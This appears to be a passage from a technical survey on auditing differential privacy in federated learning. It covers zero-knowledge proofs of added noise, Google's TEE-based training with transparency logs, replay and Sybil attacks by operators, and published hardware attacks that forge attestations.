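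This reply is sound in principle, but it relies on whoever issues the keys to give each person only one, even if that person has three devices. An operator who can issue keys can also issue them to invented people. The paper leaves an efficient version, and a proof that it stops subtler manipulation of the data, to future work. A simpler precaution is to add enough noise for the largest plausible number of copies. If nobody has more than three identities, tripling the noise, to a multiplier of 12.66, brings epsilon back to 1.

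### Valid proofs of a wrong calculation

A proof shows that the agreed program ran, but not that the program gives the promised epsilon, which Shamsabadi and colleagues explicitly exclude from what their system certifies. This gap appears in their own experiment, where the program shuffled the data but the calculation of epsilon assumed Poisson sampling, the mismatch that Annamalai and colleagues measured. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that their protocol could use Poisson sampling with negligible overhead.

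Their definition of neighbouring datasets also lets one record replace another, which doubles the sensitivity, but the standard accounting method they used was derived for adding or removing a record. The certified value of 0.55 is therefore reliable only as a description of the program's settings.

VeriDP has a mismatch in the other direction. Its published formula takes noise sized for the sum of the gradients and adds it to their average. With 32 records in a batch, the noise is 32 times as large as the accounting requires. The excess noise reduces accuracy but does not weaken privacy. A proof would be equally valid for a program with the opposite error, which leaves almost no noise.

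Rounding causes a further problem, because proof systems work with whole numbers or fixed decimal places. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that tiny errors in each noise value barely change the noise distribution, so they increase delta only slightly. This does not follow, because noise restricted to a grid, however fine, never takes most of the values that true Gaussian noise takes, and by the measure they use the two distributions are as far apart as possible. A valid argument would have to compare the program's noise with Gaussian noise rounded to the same grid. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also state in one place that the proof covers the privacy accounting and in another that it does not, so an auditor would need to check the accounting separately.

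### What has run at federated scale

None of these systems has proved that the noise was added in a full federated training run. Confidential-DPproof was tested with one organisation and one auditor. VeriDP's federated version has been specified but not measured. Biswas and Cormode handled a million clients, but only for a single count, and the proofs of local noise cover surveys in which each client gives one answer.

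The published timings give a rough estimate of how long the server's part of the example run would take. Confidential-DPproof took 9.4 seconds to prove the noise for 8,192 features. If each feature needs one noise value and the time grows in proportion to the number of values, a million values would take about 19 minutes a round, or 32 hours for all 100 rounds. VeriDP's timings for its two image networks imply that generating the same noise would take just over a minute, or 20 to 24 minutes including the proofs that the program added the noise and updated the model.

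The two systems use different proof methods and hardware, and VeriDP computes its noise roughly, using a table of only 256 angles for sine and cosine. These differences may partly explain the large gap between the estimates. Neither estimate includes the proofs that the 1,000 clients in each round would have to produce to show that they had clipped their updates.

Even at the slower rate, an operator willing to wait a day or two could probably prove that central noise was added for a model of this size. Proving every client's training as well takes far more computation. Hardware attestation avoids most of that computation by identifying the program that ran instead of proving each calculation.

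## Trusted hardware and public logs of the training program

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor protects a program from the machine's operator by encrypting the program's memory and stopping other software from changing it. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the initial contents of that memory. On request, it signs a report, called an attestation, containing this hash and a public key that the program created. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the signing key.

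Anyone can check that the attestation report describes the published source code by compiling the code and comparing its hash with the one in the report. Only that program can decrypt data encrypted with the public key in the report. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the report takes no more computation for a long training run than for a short one, but it is only as reliable as the processor.

Google has built its recent federated systems on this idea. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the general design. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to statistics such as which topics people record with Google's Recorder app. The system Daly and colleagues describe uses the same design to train keyboard models.

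### From the phone to the training program

In the new system, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it. Training takes place later, in TEEs on Google's servers, so the phones no longer compute updates. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, holds the decryption keys. An access policy lists the programs that may use the data.

1. Google publishes the key service's software and the access policy in a transparency log, a public list to which entries can be added but from which none can be removed.
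2. The phone fetches the key service's attestation, its public key and the access policy. It checks the attestation and the log's signed confirmation that both the software and the policy are on the list.
3. The phone encrypts its data with the public key, binds the encrypted data to the policy and uploads it.
4. When training is due to start, a "root" TEE asks the key service for the decryption keys. The key service checks the root's attestation and hands over the keys only if its software matches the policy.
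5. The root TEE runs the training program. It can pass work to other TEEs after checking their attestations, and it releases the noisy models.

The phone therefore has to check only the key service. The key service checks the root TEE, which checks the workers. The phone can finish its part before any of the training machines start.

Phones reject any policy that is not in the log, so anyone can use the log to see every program a phone would accept, even without owning a phone. Without the log, an operator could send a harmless policy to an inspector's phone and a different one to everyone else's, and the inspector would have to collect records from every phone to rule this out. Google uses a log called Rekor, run by an independent non-profit organisation. Phones still rely on that organisation to confirm only entries it has published.

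### What an outsider can inspect afterwards

The access policy contains the full Python source code of the training program and hashes of the software it runs on, from the firmware up. Daly and colleagues print a policy that sets the limit _MAX_ZCDP to 0.58. The program stops with an error if it calculates a privacy loss above this limit.

The limit is expressed in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ. For every α above 1, the Rényi divergence of order α (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the results of neighbouring runs is at most ρα. For Gaussian noise with multiplier σ, ρ is 1/(2σ²), and the ρ values of successive releases add up. The example run has a ρ of 0.028. Lowering its multiplier to 0.54 would raise ρ to 1.7, so a program with a limit of 0.03 would stop. A limit of 0.58 allows an epsilon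 of up to about 5.3 at a delta of 10⁻⁶.

| Item | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Training program and its privacy limit | The full text, in the log |
| Software underneath the program | Hashes that anyone can compare with the published source code |
| Settings loaded when training starts | How the program uses them, but not their values |
| Noise multiplier and privacy budget actually used | Only that the program enforces the limit, unless the operator publishes the values |
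| Which uploads went into each round | Nothing, although the operator can see this |
| Training data, exact sums and noise values | Nothing, and the operator should not see them either |
| The phone's own checks | The source code, but not always proof that the installed app contains it |

The fourth row matters because the program chooses the noise multiplier only after it knows how many phones have uploaded data. An outsider can confirm the limit from the log but must trust the operator about any lower figure. The last row reflects a difficulty that Eichner and colleagues acknowledge. Google publishes the code for the phone's checks, but that code may end up in a proprietary app that outsiders cannot rebuild.

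Because the operator can see who takes part in each round, Daly and colleagues do not claim the lower epsilon that secret random selection would allow. They suggest hiding the selection in future by shuffling the uploads inside TEEs or having the program request more uploads than it uses.

Google's older system provided no such record of the server's work. In the new system, an operator who wanted to train without noise would have to either publish a program that omits the noise or break the hardware's protections.

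### Results for Google's keyboard

Daly and colleagues compared an English model from the new system with the one then in use on Google's keyboard, each on 3.5 million devices. The new model had a privacy budget of 0.215 zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the old one when recalculated for the same noise method. At a delta of 10⁻⁶, these correspond to epsilons of about 3 and 5.6. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months. People typed equally fast with both models and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about equally often.

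Most of the privacy gain came from better scheduling. The older system had to use whichever phones were idle and charging, so some phones took part often and others never did. The new system collects the data first and spreads each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In a comparison at 5,000 rounds, the shortest gap between two contributions from one phone rose from 561 rounds to 1,822.

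More phones could also take part. For a Japanese model, the older system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, ten times as many as the model in the example run. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need graphics processors in the worker TEEs.

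### An attested program can still be wrong

Attestation identifies which program is running but doesn't establish whether that program is private. For example, Daly and colleagues print a short program that adds up numbers from phones and, after each round, releases the running total plus a random whole number from −10 to 10. They offer it to illustrate the programming interface, not as a private mechanism, yet attestation could still confirm that it was the program running.

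Suppose the true total is 500 without one person and 501 with that person. The released number lies between 490 and 510 in the first case and between 491 and 511 in the second. A result of 511 therefore proves that the person took part, and a result of 490 proves that they did not. Each of these results has a probability of 1/21 in the case where it can occur, so delta is 1/21, or about 0.048, for every release, whatever the value of epsilon.

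Because the program releases a running total, a person who joins in the first round affects every release. After 100 releases, an attacker who knows everyone else's numbers has a 99% chance of having seen at least one that reveals whether that person took part. The program also doesn't limit the number one person can add, and if that number were 21 or more, a single release would reveal their participation. A TEE would attest to this program just as it would to a correct one.

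Cheu and colleagues describe a subtler mistake, in which the amount of noise reveals private data. Their program counts how many people fall into each of several groups, and the noise has to grow with the number of groups one person may join. Suppose the program set that limit from the data, by ranking 100 people from fewest groups joined to most and using the 83rd person's number. An operator could combine Alice's data with 82 fake people in one group each and 17 fake people in two groups each. The limit would then be one if Alice joined one group and two if she joined two, which would double the noise. The operator could subtract the fake data and measure the noise to tell which was true. Cheu and colleagues prevent this by choosing the limit with a differentially private method on a separate part of the data.

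Some programs also include secret code, such as a company's own way of preparing each person's data. Eichner and colleagues show that this need not weaken the guarantee if the secret code processes one person's data at a time and keeps no information from one person to the next. If the code had access to all the data in a round of the example run, it could replace all 1,000 updates with copies of one client's update. That client could then change the sum by 1,000, and noise of 4.22 would hide almost none of that change.

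Publishing the program lets auditors search for coding errors in the version that ran, but only if they can understand it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists this as an open problem, because a policy that handles correlated noise across many TEEs can become too complicated to convince an outside researcher. Phones could also require an independent auditor's signature before accepting a policy. Eichner and colleagues' design allows this, but Google's production system did not use this option when they wrote.

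Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) object in *DataGuard* that someone has to examine and sign the code again after every change. They propose building the noise step into the client's processor instead. The training program can run any computation, but the hardware marks data as safe only if a built-in module has clipped it and added noise, and only marked data may leave the device. In simulations of four machine-learning processors, this slowed training by less than 0.3%. The design protects clients from a faulty or malicious training app, but it relies on local noise, which makes the model less accurate.

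### Restarted and repeated rounds

A correct program can still leak if the operator runs part of it more than once. Suppose the operator executes round 7 of the example run 100 times, with the same clients and fresh noise each time. Averaging the results reduces the noise to a tenth, which raises epsilon from 1 to about 13.5, the same as for a client who joins all 100 rounds.

Reusing the same noise does not solve the problem, because the operator could run the round once with a given client and once without, then subtract one result from the other. The noise would cancel and leave that client's exact update.

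DP-FTRL gives the operator another way in, because each round's noise contains part of the previous round's. In the simple form with λ = 0.9, the noise in round 8 is z₈ − 0.9z₇. The operator could proceed as follows:

1. It fills round 8 with Sybil clients that send zeros, so the result is pure noise.
2. It returns the program to the end of round 7 and repeats round 8 with a fresh z₈, 100 times in all. The average is close to −0.9z₇, which reveals z₇.
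3. It returns to the end of round 6 and repeats round 7 with Sybils in the same way, which reveals z₆.
4. It subtracts the noise it now knows, z₇ − 0.9z₆, from the original result of round 7. Only about 11% of that round's noise remains.

The honest clients from round 7 took no part in the repeats, so they have no way of noticing them.

A TEE does not prevent these attacks by itself. It loses its memory when it crashes, so long-running programs save their state in encrypted form on an ordinary disk. The operator cannot read or alter the saved state, but it can give the program an old copy or start two programs from the same copy. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that saving nothing is also unsafe, because the server could pretend to have crashed and secretly continue the run with Sybils, and honest clients could not distinguish this from a real crash.

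### Replicated servers or random auditors

Google keeps the history in several TEEs at once. Its key service uses one database for both the decryption keys and the record of what each program has released, and each TEE holds a copy in memory. The TEEs use RAFT, a protocol that accepts a change only after a majority of them have recorded it. An operator who restarted the whole group to erase the history would also erase the keys, making the uploads unreadable.

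The training program can release a result only if the key service updates its record at the same moment. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its state after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes during round 206, it may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205. Nobody outside the TEEs has seen a result from the rounds after 200, so repeating them reveals nothing extra. The system does not allow the program to resume from round 199, because that would produce a second noisy version of the model from round 200.

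Takagi and Hasegawa's alternative needs only one server with a TEE, because clients check the history. Every round runs in a new TEE, which reads the history from a hash chain:

1. The TEE sends its attestation and the latest code in the chain to a group of clients chosen at random in the previous round.
2. Each of these auditors checks the attestation and signs, unless it has already signed for the same code.
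3. If enough auditors sign, the TEE randomly chooses the auditors for the next round and adds their names to the chain.
4. Only then does it add up the clients' updates and release the noisy sum.

To run a round twice from the same point, the server would need two sets of signatures from the same auditors. Suppose there are 129 auditors and 86 must sign. Two sets require 172 signatures, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign twice, which honest auditors refuse to do. If 10% of all clients are dishonest, a random group of 129 contains about 13 dishonest clients on average, fewer than the 43 needed.

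Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that, with ten million clients, 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the chance of a successful attack below 10⁻⁸ over 10,000 rounds. The calculation assumes that 10% of clients are dishonest and another 10% drop out. This chance adds to delta, so a delta of 10⁻⁶ would become 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. For each audit, the client downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes, and the average client would perform 0.13 audits over the run. If only half the clients are available at a time, many more auditors are needed, because the server could offer a pool with a larger share of dishonest clients.

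Google's key service loses the data if most of its machines fail together, and Takagi and Hasegawa argue that its replication involves so much code that errors are hard to rule out. The central part of their program has about 700 lines, excluding libraries, and they checked its design with an automated prover for the case where all clients are honest. But their system works only if millions of phones carry out their checks correctly, and a faulty app could halt training. It also relies on a trusted list of clients to limit Sybils. Google's system already trains models that are in use, while Takagi and Hasegawa have built a prototype and measured its messages.

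Sybils are much less dangerous in Google's system when they only supply data. If 999 of the 1,000 clients in a round were fake, the program would still add the full noise of 4.22, and the one real client's epsilon would stay at 1. With distributed noise, the same attack raised that client's epsilon to about 63.

### Side channels and forged attestations

All these guarantees assume that the processor keeps the program's memory secret and truthfully reports which program it is running. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from their threat model. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, likewise qualify Google's promise as "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

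A side channel reveals data indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes, the length of an encrypted message or the order in which a program uses its memory. The promised noise does not prevent these leaks, because they happen before the program adds it. Developers can reduce the risk by writing programs that perform the same steps whatever the data contains.

*SKYFALL* describes a flaw in AMD processors that can leave data from a protected program in a cache, where privileged software can recover it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. If an operator could extract the key service's keys, it could decrypt the uploads without running any training program, and the log would contain nothing unusual.

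Other attacks make the attestation false. *Mior* (2026) describes one against AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology Google used for its Recorder statistics. The attacker interferes with the processor's start-up so that part of its memory protection stays off. In one test, the researchers copied the hash of a harmless program into a malicious one, and the processor then signed reports describing the harmless program. The attack requires control of the server's basic software and of a device such as a graphics card, both of which a data-centre operator has.

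In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar forgery on Intel's TDX by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The parts cost $159, and someone with access to the machine can install the board in minutes. The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. That data still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not show whether it is current. The same board can also interfere with protected programs on AMD machines.

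An operator with a forged attestation could run a training program that adds no noise. The key service would receive the hash of the approved program and release the keys. Neither the phones nor the log would show the change.

The Hacker News reports that AMD listed fixes for both attacks on its processors, dated August 2026. AMD planned to send server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about their attack before publishing it. Access policies can require a minimum firmware version, so a key service can refuse machines without the fixes. This does not stop attacks that also work on up-to-date machines, and The Hacker News says DDRop works on up-to-date machines with Intel's TDX (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026)).

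Some attacks exploit the connection instead of the processor. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that, under a widely used way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection, a client can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a malicious machine. This is possible because attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location. The researchers tested seven ways of binding attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

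One response is to rely less on hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a statistics system that combines people's data cryptographically, so Google can obtain only anonymised totals. TEEs provide a further layer of protection.

### What a break means for earlier records

After an attack on the hardware is discovered, the transparency log still shows which programs the phones would have accepted. The evidence of which program actually ran comes from the attestation reports, and an auditor can no longer use a report from a vulnerable machine to tell an honest run from a forged one. Installing the fix protects later runs but does not make the old reports reliable. For those, the auditor would have to find out which firmware the machine had at the time and who could have controlled it.

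A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can produce a false report at any time and backdate it. Old reports can then be trusted only if someone independent recorded them before the theft. Takagi and Hasegawa mention an earlier attack, SGAxe, that could expose such keys on Intel processors.

Old uploads are safer than old reports if the key service has already deleted the uploads' decryption keys. An attacker who first breaks into the hardware after the deletion cannot decrypt the uploads, but one who copied the keys earlier still can. Outsiders cannot verify when the service deleted the keys, because it relies on a clock that the operator supplies.

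The models released during training provide evidence that does not depend on the hardware. An auditor who has these checkpoints and knows how the program updated the model can use the length of each change to detect missing noise, but not to determine whether someone also copied the raw data.
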